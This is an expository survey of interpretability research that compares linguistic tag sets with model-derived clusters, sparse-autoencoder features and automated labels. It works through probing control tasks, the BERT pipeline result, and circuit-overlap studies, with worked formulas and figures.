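# Linguistic Taxonomies and Model-Generated Concept Categories in Interpreting Neural Networks

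## What is being categorised, and who can supply the categories?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, much of this work consists of sorting parts of the network into categories. A researcher takes a part, finds out when it is active or what happens without it, and gives it a name such as "plural nouns", "French" or "refusal". At first the names came from linguistics, which already had lists of them. Since about 2022, many have come from groupings that form inside the network during training, or from a second language model that writes a label for each part. People still disagree about whether the newer names describe a network better than the old ones, and the disagreement is confusing because they often have different parts of the network in mind and mean different things by "model-generated".

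*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) lists the ten words that most strongly activate neuron 1590 in a network that translates English into French. The words are 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43 and 49. The paper labels the neuron "Cardinality", which is reasonable, but "two-digit numbers" fits just as well. A grammarian might use CD, the part-of-speech tag for cardinal numbers. "Number in a citation" is also a reasonable guess, because the network learned from United Nations documents, which number their resolutions. These labels imply different responses to "seven" or to 2216, and the ten words aren't enough to choose between them.

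Names finer than part-of-speech tags can matter. The tag CD covers all cardinal numbers, but in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) found separate groups for decimals in percentages and decimals in sums of money inside BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

### Neurons, clusters and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each vector, mixing in information from the surrounding text. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token.

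The smallest unit that researchers label is a neuron, but the meaning of the word has changed. In the 2018 translation study, a neuron is any single position in a layer's vector. Researchers working on transformers, the design behind current language models, usually use the word more narrowly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one intermediate value inside a layer's feed-forward block, also called an MLP. The block takes the token's vector, computes a larger set of intermediate values (typically four times as many as the vector has positions), and uses each value to scale a fixed direction that it adds back to the vector. Each neuron therefore has both a pattern that makes its value large and a direction that it adds. Researchers also label the attention heads in each layer, which carry information from one token to another.

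A cluster is a group of vectors that lie close together. To find clusters in their BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues put each word occurrence in its own group, then repeatedly made the merger that kept the groups tightest until 1,000 groups remained. A latent concept is a group of words found by such a procedure, without anyone labelling the words beforehand. Dalvi and colleagues were slightly stricter, using the term only when a human annotator could see what a cluster's words had in common, though they allowed that BERT might group words by some relation that people can't grasp.

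A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = f(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

The encoder $f$ turns $h$ into $m$ coefficients, most of them zero. Each coefficient $z_i$ scales one dictionary direction $d_i$, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while keeping few coefficients active, either through a penalty or by zeroing all but the $K$ largest. The dictionary can have more entries than $h$ has dimensions. The reasoning is that text on the internet covers a huge range of concepts, but any one sentence contains very few.

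Each coefficient, with its direction, is a feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a text has or lacks, expressed in ordinary language. Finding the concept that matches a feature takes extra work, because the training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction regardless of meaning. One of their example labels, "two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range", is narrower than anything the translation study proposed for neuron 1590.

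A neutral word for all of these things, whether neuron, set of neurons, cluster or feature, is unit.

### Why one neuron can seem to mean several things

Neuron 1925 in the translation network is labelled "Month". Nine of its top ten words are months, and the other is "presidential". This is a mild case of polysemanticity, in which a single neuron activates on seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation, which Feldhus and Kopf repeat, is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. SAEs became popular largely as a way to separate these concepts.

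In October 2026, Cammarata challenged that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argued that most of the apparent disorder arises because neurons begin responding to related inputs as they develop. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final behaviour would find it arbitrary. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is either the positive or the negative range of a neuron's values. It makes sense to count the two poles separately because they can respond to different things. In the 2018 translation network, neuron 1902 had strongly positive values for the present-tense verb "supports" and strongly negative values for the past-tense verb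 "misappropriated".

Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what the researcher takes to be a single concept. So the number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on the researcher's list of categories.

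The category also depends on whether the researcher looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates never mentions John. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

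Even if every neuron had a clean name, explanations could still be long, because each token may depend on many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

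### What linguistics has to offer

A linguistic taxonomy is a set of categories that linguists created to describe text. The ones interpretability researchers borrow describe text at four levels.

Morphology concerns the form of words. The tag JJS, for instance, marks superlative adjectives such as "greatest". Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences, and B-NP marks a word that begins a noun phrase. Semantics concerns meaning, and MOY marks a month of the year, the category that neuron 1925 nearly fits. Discourse concerns how one statement relates to the next. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) gives the example "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen", which is tagged Contingency.Result because the second half is a consequence of the first. If "but" replaces "so", the sentence needs a different ending, such as "the canteen is closed", and a different tag, from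 the Comparison family.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) uses detailed tag sets, with 36 part-of-speech tags (plus 12 for punctuation, currency signs and the like) and 73 semantic tags. It also uses simpler lexical categories, such as capitalisation and shared word endings.

Linguistic categories are also less settled than they look from outside. Sajjad and colleagues treat parts of speech as morphology, while *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses part-of-speech labels to identify what it calls syntax neurons. Discourse has at least three rival frameworks. Miao and Kan had to write tables to convert between them, and in their data each framework has 10 to 17 relations. A researcher who turns to linguistics therefore still has to choose whose categories to use. It is also unclear whether any of these sets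 could accommodate something like a model's detection of its own likely error.

### Three decisions in one phrase

Categories can be "model-generated" in different ways, because a study has three tasks and can give any of them to a model while people do the rest. The first is to find the groups by deciding which neurons or words belong together. The second is to name each group. The third is to set the category scheme for those names, which is the full list of categories and any hierarchy that connects them.

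People can do all of the categorising. In the 2018 translation study, researchers chose properties from linguistics, labelled the text with standard taggers, and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A neuron counted as a verb neuron if the probe gave it a large weight for "verb". In the GPT-2 study, researchers also did the sorting themselves. They grouped neurons that recur across separately trained copies of the model into families, including "alphabet neurons", which they found for 18 of the 26 letters.

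The studied model can contribute categories through its geometry. Clustering groups activations that lie near each other, and clustering by repeated merging also produces a tree that could serve as the hierarchy. Geometry can also supply rough names. Multiplying a unit's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a label.

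The third possible contributor is a describer model, a language model that writes explanations of another model's units. In the basic method, as Peng and colleagues describe it, researchers show the describer some texts on which a feature is high and others on which it is low, then ask what the high ones share. The describer can answer with any phrase, which makes this an open vocabulary rather than a closed set of categories fixed before the study. A describer can also sort finished labels into groups or propose the category scheme itself.

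When descriptions can be worded freely, the problem with neuron 1590 recurs. *NeuronScope* (2026) compares two automated methods on the same neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. For one neuron, the older method's description covers the auxiliary verbs "is" and "be" and the pronoun "it". The newer method's description covers the same words in passages that define or characterise something, but it labels "be" a main verb, which contradicts the older label of auxiliary.

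Papers often conflate the three decisions. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), a study of models that process computer programs, presents a "model-induced taxonomy" and attributes its labels to the model's internal organisation rather than to outside ontologies. The groups do come from the studied model's geometry, but the words come from a separate describer model with its own tendencies. The study also placed 21 clusters under "Unclear Behavioral Role" because they did not fit "predefined roles", so at least part of the scheme existed before the clusters had names.

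| Who finds the groups | Who names them | Who draws up the scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with tagged text and a probe | People | Linguists | The translation study by Dalvi and colleagues |
| The studied model's geometry | People | People, adding labels as they go | The BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues |
| The studied model's geometry | A program that gives a cluster any tag that fits 90% of it | People, mostly linguists | Sajjad and colleagues |
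| The studied model's geometry | A describer model | Partly fixed in advance | *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* |
| An SAE trained on the studied model | A describer model | Nobody (open vocabulary) | The labelling recipe in Peng and colleagues |

### Naming a unit by what it does

Most of the labels so far are input-side descriptions, which state what activates a unit. An output-side description states how the unit changes what the model produces. The two can differ even when both are right. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an SAE feature that activates on the phrase "get it right" and promotes the tokens "first", "primera" and "attempt", which few people would guess from the input alone.

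Researchers define a functional category by what a unit makes the model do, regardless of the form or meaning of the text that activates it. "Raises the token John" is a small functional category, and "makes the model refuse" would be a large one. Evidence for such categories comes from ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, and steering, which artificially raises it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) shows that the distinction matters in practice, because features with a strong measured effect on the output steer the model well, while features whose activations merely match the concept in the input steer it poorly.

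Grammatical labels can mislead in a similar way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron with an automated label about Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal text. On a multilingual antonym task, the neuron's scores separated the Arabic cases from the rest without error. However, the study found no single neuron that controls the output language by itself, so categorising this one as "makes the model write Arabic" would overstate its role.

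Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that ablating a unit the model uses may change nothing, because the model may have a second route to the same answer. An artificial edit can also change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally take.

Compositional behaviours resist any single label because they depend on several properties together, none of which is enough alone. In Miao and Kan's simple example, a model needs both the information that Bob is hungry and the word "so" to continue with "he goes to the canteen". Recognising a harmful request is plausibly also compositional, since the topic, the wording and the apparent purpose may each be harmless on their own.

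"Functional" and "compositional" also have other uses in this literature. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) contrasts formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, with functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world, which may draw on abilities outside language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for that divide inside models. In this contrast, "functional" refers to a kind of ability, not to sorting units by their effects. Sajjad and colleagues use "compositional" for a cluster that mixes word types, such as one containing both geopolitical entities and their related adjectives. Two existing tags together can describe that cluster, and the model's behaviour need not depend on the combination.

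## What have linguistic categories shown, and where might they fall short?

Much of the early evidence that neural networks represent grammar came from probes. High probe scores are easy to get but hard to interpret, so the details of the experiment matter.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, started with the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They ran the sentences through ELMo, a 2018 forerunner of BERT, and saved the vector that its first layer produced for each word. They then trained probes on about 40,000 sentences to predict the tag from the vector. Their simplest probe was linear. For a word with vector $h$, it computes

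$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

For each tag, the matrix $A$ has a row of weights and $b$ has an offset. The softmax function turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct tag usually gets the highest probability. On sentences outside the training set, the probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

A probe can predict parts of speech well from ELMo's first layer by memorising each word's usual tag, because the layer's vectors also identify the word. The probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that the layer represents parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" for "walk", regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

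Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

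| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large network learned the nonsense tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer did slightly better on the nonsense version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

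Researchers usually repeat the experiment on every layer and compare the scores, but this can mislead too. Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's layers differently when the linear probe was tested on parts of speech. Accuracy was higher on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), while selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

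Control tasks also have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Real tagging involves ambiguous words, and the control task removes that ambiguity by design. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe reads a randomised model, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. This makes selectivity most useful for comparing two probes on the same layer. Between layers, it can change because the tags are easier to read or because the words are harder to recognise. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

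### BERT and the classical pipeline

Language software used to work in stages. A typical system tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found the names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

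They kept BERT's weights fixed, trained probes for eight labelling tasks, and located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights itself. If $s_\ell$ is the weight on layer $\ell$, the task's centre of gravity is $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ that layer $\ell$ brought. The average

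$$\frac{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \Delta_\ell}$$

is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right. Both measures put part-of-speech tagging first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT showed much the same order. It was an attractive result, because it suggested that training on raw text leads a network to a division of labour that engineers had once designed by hand.

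The order is only an average, though. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place. They changed the label to "organisation", meaning the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked. In a strict pipeline, a later stage couldn't correct an earlier one this way.

The two measures also differ on depth. In the larger BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts that work on easy examples. At layer 0, where a vector contains no context, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct. The second measure, unlike the first, excludes whatever the probe gets right at layer 0, so memorised words can't explain the whole ordering. For some semantic tasks, the relevant information was spread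 so evenly over the network that it makes little sense to assign them to a layer.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) looked for the pipeline in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and in a multilingual version. Both showed the same rough order, but the information for a single task was spread across layers. Nouns and adjectives became harder to identify in later layers, and the probes mostly mistook them for other types of content word. The study suggests that meaning matters more than word class for the final prediction.

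Tenney and colleagues also noted that probing can reveal a pattern in the activations, but not how the model uses it.

### Changing the grammar from inside

Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out whether it uses a grammatical property. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help produce nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They took unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus and kept those whose next word had the same part of speech in the corpus and in ten completions by another model. For each sentence, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the prediction and kept the top 5% in each layer. From these, they chose neurons that appeared often and favoured some word classes over others.

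Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. Adjectives were the most affected (59.2%) and nouns the least (22.3%). Random neurons are a weak control, however, because the selected neurons were chosen to have a large influence on the output, and disabling any set of influential neurons might disrupt a prediction. A stricter control would use equally influential neurons that are not associated with a particular word class.

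The same study trained classifiers to predict the next word's part of speech from which of the chosen neurons were influential. Accuracy averaged 73% in the first five layers and 92% in the last five. These classifiers tagged a word that Llama was about to write, while the BERT probes tagged a word that the model was reading, so this result does not necessarily contradict the BERT finding that part of speech came first. The tag "noun" can therefore describe either the word a model is reading or the word it is about to write.

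Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied one grammatical choice in much more detail, such as the choice of "are" over "is" after "the men in the park". They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for generating a plural verb. Removing such features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones. Editing the corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark, which linguists call a privative contrast. They got similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Here linguistics provided both a label and an explanation of why editing plural features had more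 effect than editing singular ones.

They also found that a single pair of verbs is a poor test for grammatical number. "Is" and "are" differ in number, but both can also begin a present progressive ("is walking"), so a feature that affects them may relate to tense and aspect rather than number. They therefore measure the model's preference using many verb pairs.

### Sorting features by linguistic level

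In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent attempt to apply a linguistic taxonomy. They took 145 phenomena from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, covering morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics (the use of language in context). For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that don't. They then searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for matching SAE features.

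They scored each feature on two probabilities. Sufficiency, $PS$, is the chance that adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, given that it was off. Necessity, $PN$, is the chance that removing the phenomenon turns it off, given that it was on. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{FRC} = \frac{2 \cdot PS \cdot PN}{PS + PN}$$

which is low if either probability is low. GPT-4o then checked the ten best features for each phenomenon. In the selected features, the average score ranged from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to 0.86 for Chinese syntax, with the English averages in between. These averages are somewhat flattering, because Jing and colleagues used the same scores to select the features.

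The edited sentences can also make it unclear what a feature tracks. One of the pairs for plural nouns is "I like these books" and "I like these book". A feature that tracks plurals would respond differently to the two sentences, but so would a feature that tracks whether a sentence is grammatical.

Interventions on single features had modest effects. Human evaluators couldn't easily see the difference, so Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a linguistic phenomenon had become more or less prominent. Boosting a politeness feature succeeded in 60% of trials, against 32% for random features, and removing it succeeded in 44%, against 20%. Boosting a past-tense feature succeeded in only 12% of trials, against 4%. Removing a simile feature succeeded slightly less often than removing random ones (48% against 52%). The paper describes the causal effects as clear for every feature tested,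 but it is safer to conclude that boosting worked better than chance for each reported feature and that removal worked convincingly only for politeness. This is probably because, as Jing and colleagues say themselves, several features contribute to the same phenomenon, so the rest can compensate when one is removed.

To see which phenomena each layer handles, they ran 50 English sentences through the model and listed the most active linguistic features. Morphology and basic syntax dominated layers 0 to 2, complex syntax layers 3 to 8, discourse and pragmatics roughly layers 9 to 16, and figurative language and deeper semantics the remaining layers. This order resembles the BERT pipeline, which was reported six years earlier in a much smaller model. The stages are just as untidy as BERT's, since metaphor is listed for both layers 3 to 8 and the last stage, and politeness for both of the last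 two stages.

The Chinese and English features overlapped more for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. However, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), which combines SAEs with interventions on the features they find, reports grammatical representations shared across typologically diverse languages.

### Does grammar have its own circuits?

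*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* tests the broader distinction Mahowald and colleagues drew between formal competence, such as grammar and word meanings, and functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. If a model used separate mechanisms for the two, it would at least be clear which parts of the model linguistic categories should describe.

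The study uses five formal tasks. The model has to make a verb agree with its subject, choose a pronoun that matches a character's gender, choose "never" where "ever" would be ungrammatical, complete "Roses are a type of" with "flower", and form the plural of an invented noun such as "trult". In the five functional tasks, it has to identify who received an object, track which object is in which box, recall an object's colour, finish a range of years with a later year, and name a country's capital. The study also runs the capitals task in reverse. It tests base models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

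For each task and model they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections among attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to do the task. They ranked connections by their estimated effect and kept adding them until the circuit was at least 85% faithful. Faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the normal model's performance. To measure $m_C$, the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". To get $m_\emptyset$, they run the whole model on the contrasting prompt. The circuits were small, from 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3.00% for colours.

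The formal circuits share fewer connections than we would expect if grammar had a network of its own. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Naming a capital and naming its country reached 0.43, but those are nearly the same task. When the researchers grouped tasks by overlap, invented plurals, verb agreement and "never" came together, but the next task to join them was the one about years. The "flower" task joined the tasks about boxes and colours.

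A second measure, the faithfulness of one task's circuit when run on another task, more strongly supported the distinction between formal and functional tasks. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks of different types, depending on which type of task the circuit came from. Grouping tasks by these scores put the formal ones together. The pattern was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

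The study concludes that models have no single region for formal language, though the formal circuits are similar in what they can do. It gives weight to this similarity because the overlap measure counts every shared connection equally, even those that matter little. That is reasonable, but 0.11 is still a low score, since it means a typical grammar circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another grammar task. The tasks grouped under "syntax" may therefore not correspond to any one part of the model, even if the grouping is a good one.

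### Four reasons to expect gaps

Linguistic categories clearly correspond to things that models represent and sometimes use, but there are four reasons to expect them to miss a good deal.

A study that uses a fixed set of categories can find only those categories. Saki Norouzi and colleagues searched for neurons that favour four word classes, so they could not find any other kind. LinguaLens covers 145 linguistic phenomena, but a feature that matches none of them doesn't appear in the results. A wrong match could be worse than no match. For example, a neuron might become active when the model encounters a person it has no information about. Most of its activity would be on names, so a study with only part-of-speech tags would label it "proper noun" and count it as a success. One remedy is to start from the model's own clusters and count how many match a tag, as Sajjad and colleagues did.

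Linguistic categories may also be coarser or finer than the model's. One of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features seemed to respond specifically to plural nouns for humans, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words separated it from the subject. The first is a small problem for linguistics, which has long distinguished human from non-human nouns, even if the standard English tags don't. The second is harder to fit into linguistic categories, because English has the same agreement rule for "The men are" and "The men in the park are", and the feature reflects how the model carries out that rule. Tags can also be too fine if a late layer no longer distinguishes nouns from adjectives, as the BERTje result suggests.

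Labels that depend only on the text can't distinguish between model states that produce the same sentence. "She was born in Leeds" has the same tags, parse and semantic roles whether the model learned the fact in training or is making it up. Tags also don't show how a unit affects the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70M, more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb. However, "generate a plural verb" is also a grammatical category, and it describes an effect. This objection is therefore strong against labels copied from a tagged corpus, but much weaker against grammatical concepts in general.

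Finally, some behaviours are compositional, probably including the recognition of harmful requests, so a tag from any one linguistic level covers only part of them. A single label can also cover more than one effect. When Jing and colleagues removed a simile feature while the model was describing winter, the description became plainer as well as more literal, and they concluded that the feature also contributes to vividness. A researcher who already suspects a particular combination can train a probe for it, but there are too many combinations to test them all, since the 99 English phenomena in LinguaLens form 4,851 pairs and 156,849 triples.

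### Could linguists add the missing categories?

Linguistics includes more than the tag sets that interpretability researchers usually borrow. Pragmatics covers what people imply. Speech act theory classifies utterances by what the speaker is doing, such as asserting, requesting or promising. Evidentiality is the marking of how a speaker knows something. Turkish has a verb ending for events that the speaker didn't witness, and English speakers can use "apparently" or "reportedly". Asking for help with a crime is a speech act, and doubt about one's source is close to what "apparently" expresses. Perhaps the usual taxonomies are just incomplete, and researchers should extend them before replacing them.

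None of the eight tasks in the BERT pipeline study concerns speech acts or evidentiality, and Jing and colleagues observe that earlier work tends to cover one or a few phenomena, often within a single subfield. LinguaLens adds politeness, euphemism and several classes of speech act, and politeness had the strongest intervention result of any feature it reports. So the neglect of pragmatics in earlier work doesn't show that pragmatic categories don't work.

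Adding categories helps with the limits of a closed set and provides some of what is needed to describe behaviours that combine several properties. It helps less with the difference between the text and the model's internal state. Evidential words express what a speaker claims about a source. A model can write "reportedly" about a well-documented event and then give an invented date without hedging, so a scheme that tracked evidentiality would flag the statement about the event but not the invented date. The added categories would work better if the internal state behind an invented date shared features with the hedging words, which an experiment could check.

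It is also unclear how broad a scheme can be and still count as linguistic. Mahowald and colleagues place pragmatics under functional competence, along with reasoning about other people's minds. The circuit study left that area out because models were generally poor at it, so it offers no evidence on whether pragmatics shares circuits with grammar or with reasoning.

The methods would have to change as well. The edits in LinguaLens are meant to remove a phenomenon while preserving the sentence's content, which is feasible for a passive verb or a polite phrase but much harder for a harmful purpose. For example, changing a question about a lethal dose into one about a safe dose changes what the question is about, so a feature that responded to the difference might be tracking the topic, the danger or the request.

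## Do a model's own groupings match linguistic categories?

Researchers can avoid starting from a fixed list of tags by clustering the model's activations first and then comparing the clusters with linguistic categories. Dalvi and colleagues found that about 30% of the clusters in BERT's last layer matched a part-of-speech tag. Later papers report anything from 13% to 87% for what looks like the same measurement on BERT. The figures differ so much because the studies used different layers, words and clustering methods, and because some of the models had received extra training.

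### From word vectors to 1,000 clusters

Dalvi and colleagues began with 250,000 sentences of news text from 2018, about 5 million tokens. They kept only about 210,000 of those tokens because clustering by repeated merging compares every vector with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors and reaches about 400 gigabytes at 200,000. They dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, and all closed-class words, which belong to parts of speech that rarely gain new members, such as determiners or prepositions. For each remaining token, they saved BERT's vector at every layer, averaging the vectors of the pieces when BERT had split a word.

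To decide which clusters to merge next, they used Ward's criterion, which selects the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between tokens and the centres of their clusters. If clusters $A$ and $B$ have $|A|$ and $|B|$ tokens and centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, merging them adds

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Suppose four decimal numbers lie on a line, with two percentages at positions 1 and 2 and two sums of money at positions 6 and 8. Each step makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance between the numbers and their group's mean. Merging the two percentages adds ½ × 1² = 0.5, the smallest increase, so it happens first. Merging the two sums of money adds ½ × 2² = 2, while merging the nearer one with the percentages would add ⅔ × 4.5² = 13.5, so the money forms its own pair. Joining the two pairs would add 1 × 5.5²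 = 30.25. Whether the result is one "decimals" group or separate "percentages" and "money" groups depends on whether the researcher stops before this last merge.

Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters. Two standard methods for choosing the number automatically gave unreliable results, so they looked for a number that would avoid producing many clusters with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words.

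### What counts as a match

To compare the clusters with linguistic categories, they trained a tagger for each of the main tag sets and ran it over the same sentences. If $n_t(C)$ is the number of tokens in cluster $C$ that have tag $t$, the cluster matches when

$$\max_t \frac{n_t(C)}{|C|} \ge 0.9$$

The average cluster has 210 tokens, so it needs 189 with the same tag to match. A cluster of that size with 195 decimals and 15 other words would match the tag CD, which covers 93% of it. A cluster with 120 past-tense verbs, 75 past participles and 15 other words would match no tag, because the most common one covers only 57% of it, even though 93% of its tokens are verbs. Such cases are common enough that when Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

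| Tag set | Number of tags | Last-layer clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, merged | 9 | About 500 |
| Parts of speech | 44 | 297 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 96 |
| CCG supertags (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 1,272 | 87 |
| Phrase chunks | 22 | 63 |

One cluster can match several tag sets, so the rows don't add up to a total. Larger tag sets mostly match fewer clusters. We should expect this whatever BERT has learned, because each tag covers fewer words. Phrase chunks are the exception, probably because a chunk tag depends on a word's position in its phrase. For example, "greatest" begins the noun phrase in "greatest hits" but not in "the greatest hits".

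Another 229 clusters (23%) matched a pattern of capital letters, but capitalization may not be why those words cluster together. In a similar test by Sajjad and colleagues, more than 98% of the clusters that matched on capitals consisted of named entities.

A cluster also only has to fall inside a tag to count as a match; it doesn't have to contain much of what the tag covers. A cluster of months would count as a part-of-speech match because months are proper nouns, even if BERT had grouped them entirely by meaning. With 1,000 clusters and 44 tags, most clusters have to be narrower than a tag.

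Two of BERT's clusters contain decimals, one for percentages and one for money. Both match CD, the part-of-speech tag for cardinal numbers, so both count as successes for the tags, although Dalvi and colleagues present them as evidence that the tag is too coarse. Each cluster's next merger is with the other, so BERT's tree also contains a general group of decimals, and a researcher who asked for fewer clusters might have seen only that group. The split is still informative because it separates percentages from money rather than large numbers from small ones.

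### What people saw in the clusters

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful. Of 187 pairs of sibling clusters, 142 also formed a meaningful group when combined. The annotators created 174 labels as they worked, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic (the first word of a sentence).

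These figures are weaker evidence that BERT organises words by meaning than they appear, because annotators were told to focus on "semantics first, syntax second". The figures also count distinct labels, not clusters, so "proper noun" counts once however many clusters carry it, while the roughly thirty labels about geographical origin each count separately.

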